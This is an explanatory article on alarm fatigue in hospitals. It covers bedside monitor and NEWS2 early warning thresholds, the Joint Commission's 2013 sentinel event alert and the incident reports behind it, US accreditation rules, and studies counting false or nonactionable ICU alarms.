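# Alarm fatigue and over-triggering from sensitive clinical thresholds

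## How clinical alarms and early warning scores work, and what alarm fatigue means

Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many earlier alarms needed no action. The term is most familiar from hospitals, where machines track patients' vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen level) and sound an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. Hospitals set these machines to react early because a missed emergency can kill, so many alarms sound for patients who are in no danger. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, warned about the problem. There is now a similar worry about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and may ask permission so often that the user stops reading the requests.

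### Bedside monitors

A bedside monitor takes continuous readings from sensors on the patient's body, such as chest electrodes or a finger clip that measures oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood is carrying). Each measurement has a threshold, and the alarm sounds when a reading crosses it. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, worked with alarm records from the intensive care units of a large German university hospital. They point out that a threshold can be an algorithm as well as a number, and that a reading can cross it while still in the normal range for humans. Monitors also sound technical alarms about their own equipment, such as when a lead comes loose.

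Alarm limits often come from a preset list rather than a judgement about the particular patient. In the children's hospital studied in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015), doctors chose one of four profiles by age, and nurses needed a doctor's order to change the settings. Most alarms for clinical conditions also sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse elsewhere on the ward could not tell from the message whether the child's heart had stopped or a sensor had come off.

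### Early warning scores

An early warning score combines several vital signs into one number. Staff measure the vital signs at intervals, give each measurement points based on how far it is from normal, and add up the points. When the total reaches a set cut-off, hospital policy requires someone to come to the patient. People usually call a signal from a score or software an "alert" and a signal from a monitor an "alarm".

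English acute hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians set out in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The College's page *The National Early Warning Score* still lists it as the latest version. NEWS2 gives 0 to 3 points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure figures), pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. For example, a breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores 0, 21 to 24 scores 2, and 25 or more scores 3. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points.

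Suppose a patient is fully alert and has a normal temperature, but is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), with an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1) and a pulse of 95 (1). No single value is extreme, but the total is 5, which is enough to trigger an urgent review. The College notes that a patient can reach 12 without scoring 3 on any sign. This is the main argument for adding the scores together instead of watching each sign separately.

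Two of the College's charts, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), fix the response at each level:

| NEWS2 score | Risk | Who responds | How often staff repeat the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | Ward staff. From 1 point up, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for more help | At least every 12 hours at 0; every 4–6 hours at 1–4 |
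| 3 in any single vital sign | Low to medium | The nurse informs the patient's medical team; usually a ward doctor carries out an urgent review | At least hourly |
| 5–6 | Medium | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests urgent assessment by a clinician or team trained in acute illness | At least hourly |
| 7 or more | High | The nurse informs the medical team at once, at specialist registrar level or above; a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer to high-dependency or intensive care | Continuously |

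In the original 2012 version, a single 3 ranked as a medium-level alert, equal to a total of 5. The College downgraded the trigger after reviewing an analysis of a large set of patient records. In that analysis, escalating care for any single 3 raised the workload by 40% compared with a cut-off of 5, but raised the detection of bad outcomes by only 3%. The 2017 report argues that an overly sensitive score "would have overwhelmed hospitals and would have justifiably fallen into disrepute".

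NEWS2 is for patients aged 16 and over who are not pregnant. Emergency departments in England are starting to use a separate score for children this winter, as Kirby (2026) reports in *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children*. The College insists that staff who are worried about a patient should call for help whatever the score. But a clinician who thinks the score is too high has to refer the decision to someone more senior, and the College recommends writing down any reason for not acting.

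### False, unimportant and actionable alarms

An alarm is nonactionable if it needs no response. Some nonactionable alarms are false, meaning that they misstate the patient's condition. For example, a patient may move and cause the sensor to slip, so that the monitor shows a fall in oxygen that has not happened. Others are accurate, as when a patient's oxygen dips below the limit for four seconds and recovers before anyone could have reached the bedside.

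Bonafide and colleagues based their classification on this difference. They filmed 40 children for a total of 210 hours, and reviewers assessed each alarm. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's physiological state, which they judged from the signal quality. A valid alarm was actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation with another clinician, or if it should have but staff missed or misread it. All other alarms were nonactionable, including technical alarms and valid but unimportant ones, which they called nuisance alarms. They avoided the words "true" and "false" because other researchers had used them in too many senses.

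Their results differ greatly depending on whether alarms are judged by validity or by the need for action. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. One could correctly report from the same recordings that about a quarter of these alarms were false or that 87% needed no action. On the general ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable. Of the heart-rate alarms there, 87.2% were valid but none were actionable.

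Better sensors can therefore solve only part of the problem. A perfect filter for false alarms would have raised the share of alarms that were actionable from 12.9% to about 17% in that intensive care unit, and from 1% to under 3% on the ward. Yet most of the software projects for reducing alarms reviewed in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* addressed only technically false alarms, not accurate but irrelevant ones.

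Other researchers define actionable alarms differently. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* uses "nonactionable" only for alarms that correctly identify the patient's condition, which excludes alarms caused by a slipped sensor. Klopfenstein and colleagues need rules that a computer can apply to millions of stored alarms, so they count an alarm as actionable only if staff carried out an intervention within a set time. Going to look at the patient does not count. Read literally, the rule also excludes an alarm for an emergency that everybody missed, because the records contain no intervention. Bonafide and colleagues would have counted that alarm as actionable. This is a drawback in a study of alarm fatigue, because the alarms that staff wrongly ignored are the ones of most interest.

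Some studies do not assess whether alarms required action. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues had nurse scientists label 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from stored recordings. This method can show whether the rhythm was real, but not whether anyone needed to attend to the patient. An older scheme by Lawless, described in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, has a separate class for alarms that staff set off while handling the patient.

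Even the total number of alarms depends on what the researchers include. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, 71.5% of the 6,571 alarms concerned the equipment, so excluding technical alarms would cut the count by more than two thirds. Some technical alarms make no sound but still appear in the monitor's log, so *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* recommends reporting audible and inaudible alarms separately. When Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) pooled the literature in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, they gave up on separating false alarms from nuisance alarms because studies measured validity in such different ways. To interpret a percentage from this literature, readers need to know which alarms the researchers counted and what they assessed about each one.

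### Measuring a cut-off

An invented example is enough to define the usual measures. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients once on a given day, and 5 of them will deteriorate. Cut-off A produces these results, rounded to whole patients:

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| No alert | 2 | 945 | 947 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-events that trigger no alert, here 945 out of 995, or 95%. Both figures apply to patients whose outcome is already known. A nurse who has just received an alert doesn't know the outcome and needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are followed by a real event. Here it is 3 out of 53, or just under 6%. The number needed to evaluate (NNE) is 1 divided by the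 PPV, so staff must examine about 18 patients to find one who is deteriorating. The alert rate is the number of alerts per 100 patients per day, here 5.3.

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argue that hospitals choosing a score should look at sensitivity together with positive predictive value (PPV), number needed to evaluate (NNE) or the alert rate. Developers more often advertise the C-statistic, the probability that a score ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not. It ignores how rare deterioration is and averages over cut-offs that no hospital would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two made-up scores, one with a C-statistic of 0.93 and one with 0.88. At a workable cut-off, the first requires nine evaluations for each real event and the second requires three, though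 the second has a lower sensitivity (70%, against 85%).

A PPV of 6% can be reasonable for an early warning score. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that doctors would normally reject a diagnostic test whose positive results were wrong half the time, but that an alert from an early warning score only requires a brief check, and the event it predicts may be a death. Over-triggering means setting a threshold so sensitive that it produces more alerts than responders can usefully examine, so 5.3 alerts per 100 patients a day might be manageable for a dedicated team but too many for a thinly staffed night shift. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also warn against too few alerts, since staff who hardly ever receive one may forget how to respond.

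A "false" alert here is one after which the patient did not deteriorate, whereas a false alarm at the bedside is one caused by a wrong measurement. All 50 false alerts in the table could have come from correct measurements of fast pulses and low blood pressure. Some of those patients may not have deteriorated because a doctor came.

### What "alarm fatigue" covers

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely or not at all. They assembled a working definition in which repeated exposure to frequent or nonactionable alarms leads to sensory overload and emotional strain, and then to reduced responsiveness. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses also describes it as sensory overload that leads to missed alarms, according to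 *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*. Paine and colleagues define it more simply as responding slowly to alarms or ignoring them.

These definitions mix a feeling with a behaviour, and a clinician can show one without the other. In the hospital interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said of the useless alerts in the record system that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This clinician doesn't feel fatigued, but disregarding the alerts is an extreme case of alarm fatigue in the behavioural sense. That sense, slower or missing responses, bears most directly on patients' safety. However, a late response counts as alarm fatigue only if earlier, needless alarms caused it, and measuring response times alone cannot establish that.

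The word also covers two possible causes of slow responses. Nurses may no longer believe the alarm. With cut-off A, 17 out of 18 checks find nothing, and nurses learn to expect that, which Michels and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect. Nurses may also believe the alarm but have no time to answer it. If each check took 20 minutes, the 53 alerts would use up nearly 18 hours of staff time a day, even if all 53 patients were deteriorating.

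*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) makes a related distinction between cognitive overload and desensitization for the drug warnings and reminders in electronic health records. Cognitive overload means that clinicians receive too much information and have too little time or attention to pick out what matters. Desensitization means that an alert loses its effect as people get used to seeing it. Distrust doesn't fit neatly into either category, though Ancker and colleagues observe that people learn from false alarms, consciously or not, that a signal is unreliable. The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative alerts or lighter work, while a hospital facing desensitization might retire old alerts or change how they look.

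In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because raising a threshold usually means that staff get fewer alarms and that a larger share of those alarms are real. If staff then respond faster, either change could explain it. Testing each cause separately requires holding the number of alarms steady while changing how many are true, which is very difficult on a working ward but fairly easy in a laboratory.

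## Incident reports and the Joint Commission's 2013 alert

The Joint Commission, the nonprofit that inspects and accredits American hospitals, collects their reports of sentinel events, meaning events that seriously harm a patient, and occasionally publishes an alert about one kind of event. Its 50th alert, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, came out on 8 April 2013. It is only three pages long, but newspapers, universities and safety organisations have often repeated its figures, and accreditation rules on alarm safety followed within months.

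### The figures in the alert

The Joint Commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function, and five in extra care or a longer stay. All but four happened in hospitals, mostly in intensive care, general medicine, emergency departments and telemetry units (where patients wear portable heart monitors). The Commission counted four major contributing factors:

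| Contributing factor | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Staff inappropriately turned alarms off | 36 |
| Alarm system absent or inadequate | 30 |
| Alarms not audible in all areas | 25 |
| Improper alarm settings | 21 |

These counts add up to 112, more than the 98 events, because one event can have several causes. People who quote the figures sometimes miss this. UCSF's *Battling Alarm Fatigue* (2013) repeats a newspaper's statement that alarms were off or not audible everywhere in more than 60% of the cases. That figure seems to come from adding 36 and 25 and dividing by 98, which gives 62%. If some events had both problems, the true share is lower and could be as low as 37%.

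The Commission lists alarm fatigue separately from the four, under "other factors", and calls it the most common contributing factor. This is the alert's main claim about alarm fatigue, but it has the least evidence of any claim in the alert. The Commission doesn't report how many of the 98 events involved alarm fatigue or who decided that they did.

The Commission also cited an estimate that 85 to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention, taken from a 2011 issue of *Horizons*, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). The alert does not explain which wards or devices the range covers, or how the need for intervention was judged. The range is plausible, since Bonafide and colleagues later found similar rates of 87% in a children's intensive care unit and 99% on a children's general ward. But the estimate is second-hand, and a hospital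 that wants to know its own rate has to measure it.

### Two deaths in 2010

The Joint Commission illustrated the danger with a death at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester, Massachusetts, citing The Boston Globe's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*. In July 2010, a large branch hit a 60-year-old man on the head while he was cutting down a tree. After surgery he was restless and kept taking off his oxygen sensor, which set off an alarm for much of one day. At about 5 p.m. on an August day, his monitors began sounding because his heart rate and breathing had sped up and his blood oxygen had fallen. State investigators found no evidence that any nurse responded until about 6 p.m., when a shriller alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. Staff resuscitated him, but the lack of oxygen had damaged his brain, and his family withdrew life support several days later.

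The many needless alarms, followed by an hour of real ones that nobody answered, strongly suggest alarm fatigue. However, the Joint Commission left out two details from the newspaper's account. A doctor had told the nurse to give the man a sedating anti-anxiety drug in small doses, up to a total of 5 milligrams, but had not written the order that way. The nurse gave all 5 milligrams at once, about an hour before the trouble began. It is unclear from the state's report how much the drug and the unanswered alarms each contributed to his death.

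The nurse, who was updating a record in another patient's room, told investigators that they thought someone else had responded. By that account, the nurse did not dismiss the alarms as false. Kathryn Pelczarski of ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices and investigates accidents involving them, had described the same assumption a few months earlier in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* (Kowalczyk, 2010). She said that on units where every nurse is responsible for every alarm, each may expect a colleague to go. Assigning each alarm to a particular nurse might fix that, but removing false alarms would not necessarily do so.

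The death that first drew wide attention to alarm fatigue happened in January 2010 at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. An 89-year-old man's heart slowed over about 20 minutes and then stopped. The most urgent alarm on his monitor, the crisis alarm, was off. Lower-level alarms beeped at the nurses' station, and warnings scrolled across three hallway signs. According to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010), ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing or seeing any of them.

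Federal inspectors reviewed the case during a routine inspection of the hospital soon afterwards. Drew and colleagues quote the inspectors' conclusion that the nurses' failure to recall the low-heart-rate alarms was "indicative of alarm fatigue which contributed to the patient's death". That failure is weak evidence of alarm fatigue on its own, because nurses who could not hear the alarms over the noise of the ward would not have recalled them either. The hospital's own investigation found that staff could not always hear alarms when a unit was very busy.

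The interviews are better evidence. In a longer investigation for the *Boston Globe*, Kowalczyk (2011) quotes the state investigators' report, in which nurses on the unit described alarm fatigue and "a desensitization to alarms after hearing them constantly throughout the workday". The nurses said this after a patient had died, when they needed an explanation, but their account fits the behaviour.

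Hospital managers told Kowalczyk in 2010 that they did not believe anyone had turned off the crisis alarm because of the noise. The chief nurse suggested that someone might have meant only to pause it during an earlier emergency. The hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors within a day of the death. Many safety experts wanted manufacturers to do the same for every monitor, but an industry working group led by the manufacturer Philips rejected the idea after caregivers objected. Staff who are already treating a patient need to be able to quiet the alarm.

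### Alarms that did not sound or that nobody heard

Two of the four factors that the Joint Commission counted, absent or inadequate alarm systems and inaudible alarms, are nearly the opposite of too many alarms. A ward with these problems needs an additional alarm or a louder one. Alarm fatigue can still be relevant, since an alarm may be missing because staff ignored an earlier one.

*State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* (Kowalczyk, 2011) describes several cases that happened in this way. At MetroWest Medical Center in 2006, the cables slipped off a man's chest nearly three hours before a nurse found him without a pulse. The monitor sounded a "leads-off" alarm, and someone silenced it without reattaching the cables. Staff missed or ignored the later beeps, and when his heart stopped, the monitor could not detect it because it had no signal. At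 UMass Memorial in 2007, a low-battery alarm sounded for about 75 minutes before the battery died. The patient, Madeline Warner, then had a cardiac arrest, and no crisis alarm sounded.

Both deaths began with a technical alarm about the equipment that staff did not act on, but a database could record either death as an absent alarm. Bonafide and colleagues classified all technical alarms as nonactionable, which is reasonable if the question is whether the patient needs treatment at that moment. But a hospital that used their percentages to decide which alarms to remove could remove the warnings that would have prevented these deaths.

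Other cases on the list have less to do with alarm fatigue than the headline implies. At Cambridge Health Alliance in 2007, nurses mixed up two patients' monitors and gave a strong heart drug to the wrong man. At New England Sinai Hospital in 2008, someone had turned down the alarm volume, and investigators never found out who. At Tobey Hospital the same year, a man's monitor showed a flat line for more than two hours because its battery had died, and the system had no audible alarm for a dying battery.

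Pennsylvania had the most thorough state system for reporting medical errors at the time, and its records allow a rough estimate of how often each kind of failure occurred. Lacker (2011), in *Physiologic Alarm Management*, describes a keyword search of reports from June 2004 to December 2010, which produced 187 reports. Analysts judged that 35 of them described a death related to alarms on patient monitors or similar equipment:

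| What went wrong | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Staff had not connected the patient to the equipment, or it had become disconnected | 14 |
| The patient was away for a test or being moved, without proper monitoring | 6 |
| Staff responded inadequately to an alarm | 6 |
| Staff silenced an alarm | 4 |
| The equipment failed or had unsuitable settings or features | 4 |
| Unknown human failure | 1 |

In 20 of the 35 deaths, the main problem was that nothing was monitoring the patient properly. Four of the six inadequate responses involved a nurse who was busy with another patient. In Lacker's descriptions, only one of those six reports mentions desensitization, in a recommendation for training. A few months earlier, ECRI analysed what appear to be the same 35 deaths for the *Boston Globe* and attributed nine to alarm fatigue, Kowalczyk reported. The difference shows how much the count depends on who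 classifies the reports. But even nine is only about a quarter of the deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the Joint Commission's description of alarm fatigue as the most common factor.

### How many deaths

According to the Joint Commission, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of medical device reports contained 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, the largest number in the alert. Kowalczyk and ECRI searched the same database for the same period and found 216. ECRI (2013), commenting on the alert the week it appeared, gave 216 as the number of reports manufacturers had sent to the FDA and did not mention the 566.

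The two counts may differ because they cover different types of device. The 216 deaths involved patient monitors, while the 566 could include ventilators and infusion pumps. But AAMI's *Clinical Alarms* (2011), which reports on a meeting of regulators, hospitals and manufacturers, puts the number for monitoring devices alone at more than 500 over four years. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, places the 566 deaths between 2005 and 2008, while the Joint Commission's press release for the alert (2013) gives only "a recent four-year period". The alert cites no source for the figure and does not describe the search behind it. The 216 figure is more trustworthy because Kowalczyk and ECRI read the individual reports and described what was in them.

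In the incident reports, hospitals nearly always began by blaming the monitor for not sounding. In 49 cases the manufacturer checked the monitor's internal log and found that the alarm had worked, though the volume was often too low to hear. In 25 cases staff had silenced the alarm, deliberately or by accident. In another 40 the alarm had not sounded, usually because staff had not switched it on or programmed it properly. In nearly 100 cases the manufacturer could not work out what had happened. Staff might have silenced an alarm because they were tired of false ones or because they had just checked the patient, and the reports often don't show which.

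The manufacturers who wrote these reports had an interest in finding that their monitors worked. Roger Mark, who studied false alarms at MIT, told Kowalczyk that missing a real event is far worse for a manufacturer than a false alarm, because of the risk of a lawsuit. But if the monitor beeps and nobody comes, people blame the nurse. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to set thresholds low, whether or not that is best for patients.

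The number of deaths is probably higher than any of these counts. Reporting to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary, and Ana McKee, its chief medical officer, acknowledged in KFF Health News' *Got alarm fatigue?* that the commission's data might cover only a small portion of events. Publicity can also affect what gets reported. The 2010 death at UMass Memorial was not reported to the state health department until the following spring, several weeks after the *Boston Globe* published its investigation.

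For the same reason, the reports cannot show whether the problem is growing or shrinking, and a footnote in the alert warns against drawing any conclusion about frequency or trends. Landro gives a later count of 138 deaths from alarm failures reported to the Commission from 2010 to June 2015, or about 25 a year, compared with about 23 a year in the alert. These similar rates don't establish that the number of deaths held steady, because it could have fallen by half while hospitals became twice as likely to report them.

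Even a complete count would not show whether needless alarms cause deaths. Incident reports describe alarms that preceded a disaster and leave out the far larger number that staff ignored without harm or answered in time. Researchers would have to compare wards or nurses with many needless alarms to others with few. Some patients might also have died anyway. Lacker told Kowalczyk that many of those in the Pennsylvania reports were elderly and extremely ill, and that a fast response might not have saved them. The reports do establish that alarms in well-equipped hospitals sometimes go unanswered for an hour or more while a patient is dying. They also describe how this happens in detail that counts of alarms can't provide.

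### Accreditation rules from 2014 to 2026

The alert advised hospitals to list their devices with alarms, check the default settings, decide which alarms are not clinically necessary, and adjust limits to individual patients. It also recommended training staff, replacing disposable sensors on schedule, and checking that critical alarms are audible throughout the ward. Some of these measures would reduce the number of alarms and others would make alarms harder to miss, which fits the mixture of causes in the incident reports. The alert cites no trial of any of the measures, and hospitals had to consider them but did not have to adopt them.

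The Commission had already tried a stronger approach. In 2003 and 2004, one of its earliest National Patient Safety Goals, which accredited hospitals must meet, covered the testing, settings and audibility of alarms. The Commission retired the goal in 2005 because it felt the issue had received enough attention, according to its *Alarm system safety* (2013). George Mills, a senior engineer at the Commission, told Kowalczyk in 2010 that inspectors in the early 2000s had sometimes found staff muffling alarms with gauze and tape. He said such problems had eased after 2005 but had recently returned.

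In March 2012 the Commission surveyed the field and received almost 1,600 responses. Among hospital respondents, 90% agreed that managing alarms was a safety issue. About 70% believed that alarms were managed effectively, but fewer than half had an organisation-wide process for managing them. When the Commission consulted on a new goal in early 2013, 75% of respondents supported it, though some worried that there were no agreed solutions. The Commission published the goal on 25 June 2013 (ECRI, *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal*, 2013).

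The new goal, NPSG.06.01.01, had two phases. During 2014, hospital leaders had to make alarm safety a priority and identify the most important alarms to manage. They had to consider the risk to patients if nobody responded, and whether each alarm was necessary or just added to the noise. From January 2016, hospitals also had to train staff and have written policies on appropriate settings, who could change an alarm's limits or turn it off, and how staff should respond. The goal generally excluded alerts from information technology, such as drug warnings in electronic prescribing systems, so it would usually have excluded early warning scores calculated by a hospital's record software too.

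The current rule, NPG.01.05.01, took effect in January 2026 as part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). Its two requirements, that hospitals identify the most important alarms and have documented policies for managing them, repeat the core of the old goal almost word for word. It does not include the older requirements for leaders to make alarms a priority and for hospitals to train staff. The next goal, NPG.01.05.02, requires written criteria for the early warning signs of deterioration and for the action staff should take.

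Neither goal sets a maximum number of alarms, a minimum share that must be actionable or a time limit for responding. The policies have to cover "clinically appropriate settings", but each hospital decides what those are. A hospital with good paperwork could therefore pass inspection without reducing needless alarms. There was a case for leaving hospitals to find their own solutions in 2014, since the incident reports can prove little about causes, but the requirements are almost exactly the same twelve years later.

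Alarms have become less prominent in ECRI's annual list of the top ten health technology hazards. They ranked second for 2010 and 2011 and first for 2012 and 2014. The 2026 list, in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, has no item about alarms. ECRI chooses its topics by expert review, drawing on accident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests, so a new hazard can push an old one off the list even if the old one is just as common as before. In 2005 the Joint Commission took a drop in visible problems as a sign of success, but it had to bring back its alarm goal nine years later.

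## Counts of monitor alarms: how many are false or need no action

Researchers study the alarms that incident reports leave out by recording every alarm on a unit for days or weeks and then judging some of them. Drew and colleagues did this at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), storing all the monitor data from five adult intensive care units for March 2013. The data covered 461 patients and 48,173 hours of monitoring.

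### One month in five intensive care units

The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

A third of the alarms were for premature ventricular contractions, early heartbeats that come singly or in short runs. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors believed these beats led to lethal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them. In a trial published in 1989, patients given drugs to treat them died more often than patients given a placebo. UCSF had silenced most of these alarms, but its monitors still generated 854,901 of them in a month.

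Four nurse scientists judged every alarm for the six types of heart rhythm that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm. They looked at seven leads (electrical views of the heart, calculated from five electrodes) and, where available, at traces of blood pressure and oxygen. For example, they called an alarm for a stopped heart false if blood pressure had not dropped at the same time, or if any lead showed a heartbeat. Pairs of judges rated 300 of the alarms independently and agreed on 95%.

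| Alarm | What it is meant to detect | Alarms | True | False rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic activity with no effective heartbeat | 158 | 107 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 260 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more beats in a row that start in the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 502 | 86.8% |
| Pause | Three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 272 | 87.7% |
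| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more beats from the lower chambers at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 224 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more beats from the lower chambers at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 40 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 1,405 | 88.8% |

The judges could not classify 15 of the alarms. At UCSF, two out of three alarms for ventricular fibrillation were real, but two out of three for a stopped heart were false.

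The overall rate of 88.8% applies only to these six types, which made up about 3% of the audible alarms and were the only ones judged. The 161,931 alarms for breathing rate or absent breathing were set to sound by default at the hospital, so they may have made up around 40% of the alarms staff heard. Drew and colleagues often noticed a flat breathing trace in patients they knew were breathing adequately, which suggests that many of these alarms were false too, but they did not count the false ones.

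### From alarm to treatment: ventricular tachycardia

Of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode without help from staff. Of the remaining 168, 25 lasted at least ten seconds and 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which practice guidelines recommend treatment. By that standard, about one alarm in 320 needed treatment.

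All 12 long episodes were cardiac arrests, and they happened in six patients. Three of the patients had do-not-resuscitate orders and died. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, one of whom survived to leave hospital.

A 30-second delay before the monitor sounded would have eliminated nearly all the needless alarms for this rhythm, but those patients would also have spent half a minute in cardiac arrest before the alarm went off. Drew and colleagues considered that delay too long. They preferred to let hospitals set the delay, and calculated that ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms.

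Short episodes may be informative even if nobody needs to treat them. *Association of ventricular tachycardia burden with 30-day in-hospital mortality* (Vajta Gomez, Pelter and colleagues, 2025) covered intensive care patients at the same hospital. The odds of dying within 30 days were 2.5 times as high for patients with one or two true episodes as for patients with none, and 3.7 times as high for those with three or more. The patients with more episodes also had more heart disease, so the episodes may reflect how ill someone is rather than cause death. A doctor could get that information from a daily summary instead of an alarm for each episode.

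### What caused the needless alarms

The judges rated the signal as poor in only about 9% of the false alarms at UCSF, so fresh electrodes would not have prevented most of them.

A more common problem was that the monitor ignored leads with a usable signal. Each contraction of the heart's lower chambers produces a spike on the trace. In patients whose spikes are small in several leads, the monitor misses beats and reports that the heart has paused or stopped (asystole). The judges could see spikes in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms they checked for this, and in 94% of the false pause alarms.

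Under the American standard, monitors ignore spikes smaller than 0.15 millivolts so that they don't count the small wave from the upper chambers as a heartbeat when the lower chambers have stopped. Drew and colleagues report that manufacturers choose a higher limit, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require the spike to reach it in more than one lead. A lower limit would cause fewer false alarms for a stopped heart but leave less margin against missing a real stop.

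Movement caused many of the other false alarms. When a patient brushes their teeth, six leads can show what looks like a lethal rhythm while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, so a nurse often couldn't see the normal one without printing the full recording.

Pacemakers also caused monitor errors, because a paced beat looks much like one that starts in the lower chambers by itself. The UCSF monitors had a setting for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of those patients. Bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical pathways that widens the spike, caused similar errors.

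Limits that were not adjusted for the patient caused another kind of needless alarm, in which the measurement was correct but useless. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that the staff already knew about. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that in a Finnish surgical unit, the limit differed from the preset value in only 1.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition.

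### A few patients produce most of the alarms

A single patient at UCSF, who had bundle branch block and weak signals in six of the seven leads, produced 5,725 of the 12,671 judged alarms, or 45%. The false-alarm rate of 88.8% therefore depends heavily on this patient. Drew and colleagues don't give a separate rate for everyone else, but their totals imply that it was at least about 80%. Even if all 5,725 of that patient's alarms were false, 5,526 of the other 6,946 must have been false too.

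The false-alarm rates for individual alarm types are less reliable. For ventricular tachycardia, excluding the 334 true alarms from the patient with the implanted device raises the rate from 87% to 95%.

Capping the number of alarms per patient is one way to limit this effect. Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *VTaC*, collected ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals with monitors from three manufacturers, taking at most five from each patient's recording. Of the 5,037 alarms they could classify, 71% were false. The cap probably explains part of the difference from UCSF, but they also used a slightly looser definition of the rhythm and excluded alarms their experts could not classify.

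In an older database that Lehman and colleagues use for comparison, only 47% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms were false. Every patient in it had a pressure sensor inside an artery, and Drew and colleagues point out that such patients are usually sedated and move less. The share of false alarms for a single rhythm can therefore range from about half to nearly all, depending on the patients.

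Experts also disagree about which alarms are false. Lehman and colleagues had two people label each alarm independently, and the labels differed for 21% of alarms. Agreement may have been higher at UCSF because one teacher had trained all four judges and discussed cases with them almost daily.

Developers still use the VTaC alarms to test software for silencing false ones. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms but also silenced 1.5% of the real ones. It is hard to judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm, because the labels don't distinguish a brief, harmless episode from a cardiac arrest.

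Alarm counts are also uneven at hospitals other than UCSF. Schondelmeyer, Brady and colleagues (2018), in *Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates at 5 Children's Hospitals*, counted a total of 147,213 audible alarms about patients' conditions at five American hospitals, over one day at each. On average, a quarter of the monitored beds produced 71% of the alarms on general wards, 63% in children's intensive care and 61% in newborn intensive care. Adjusting the limits for a few patients might therefore quieten a unit more than changing the defaults for everyone. But Schondelmeyer and colleagues did not check whether the alarms were valid, and the patients with the most alarms may also be the sickest.

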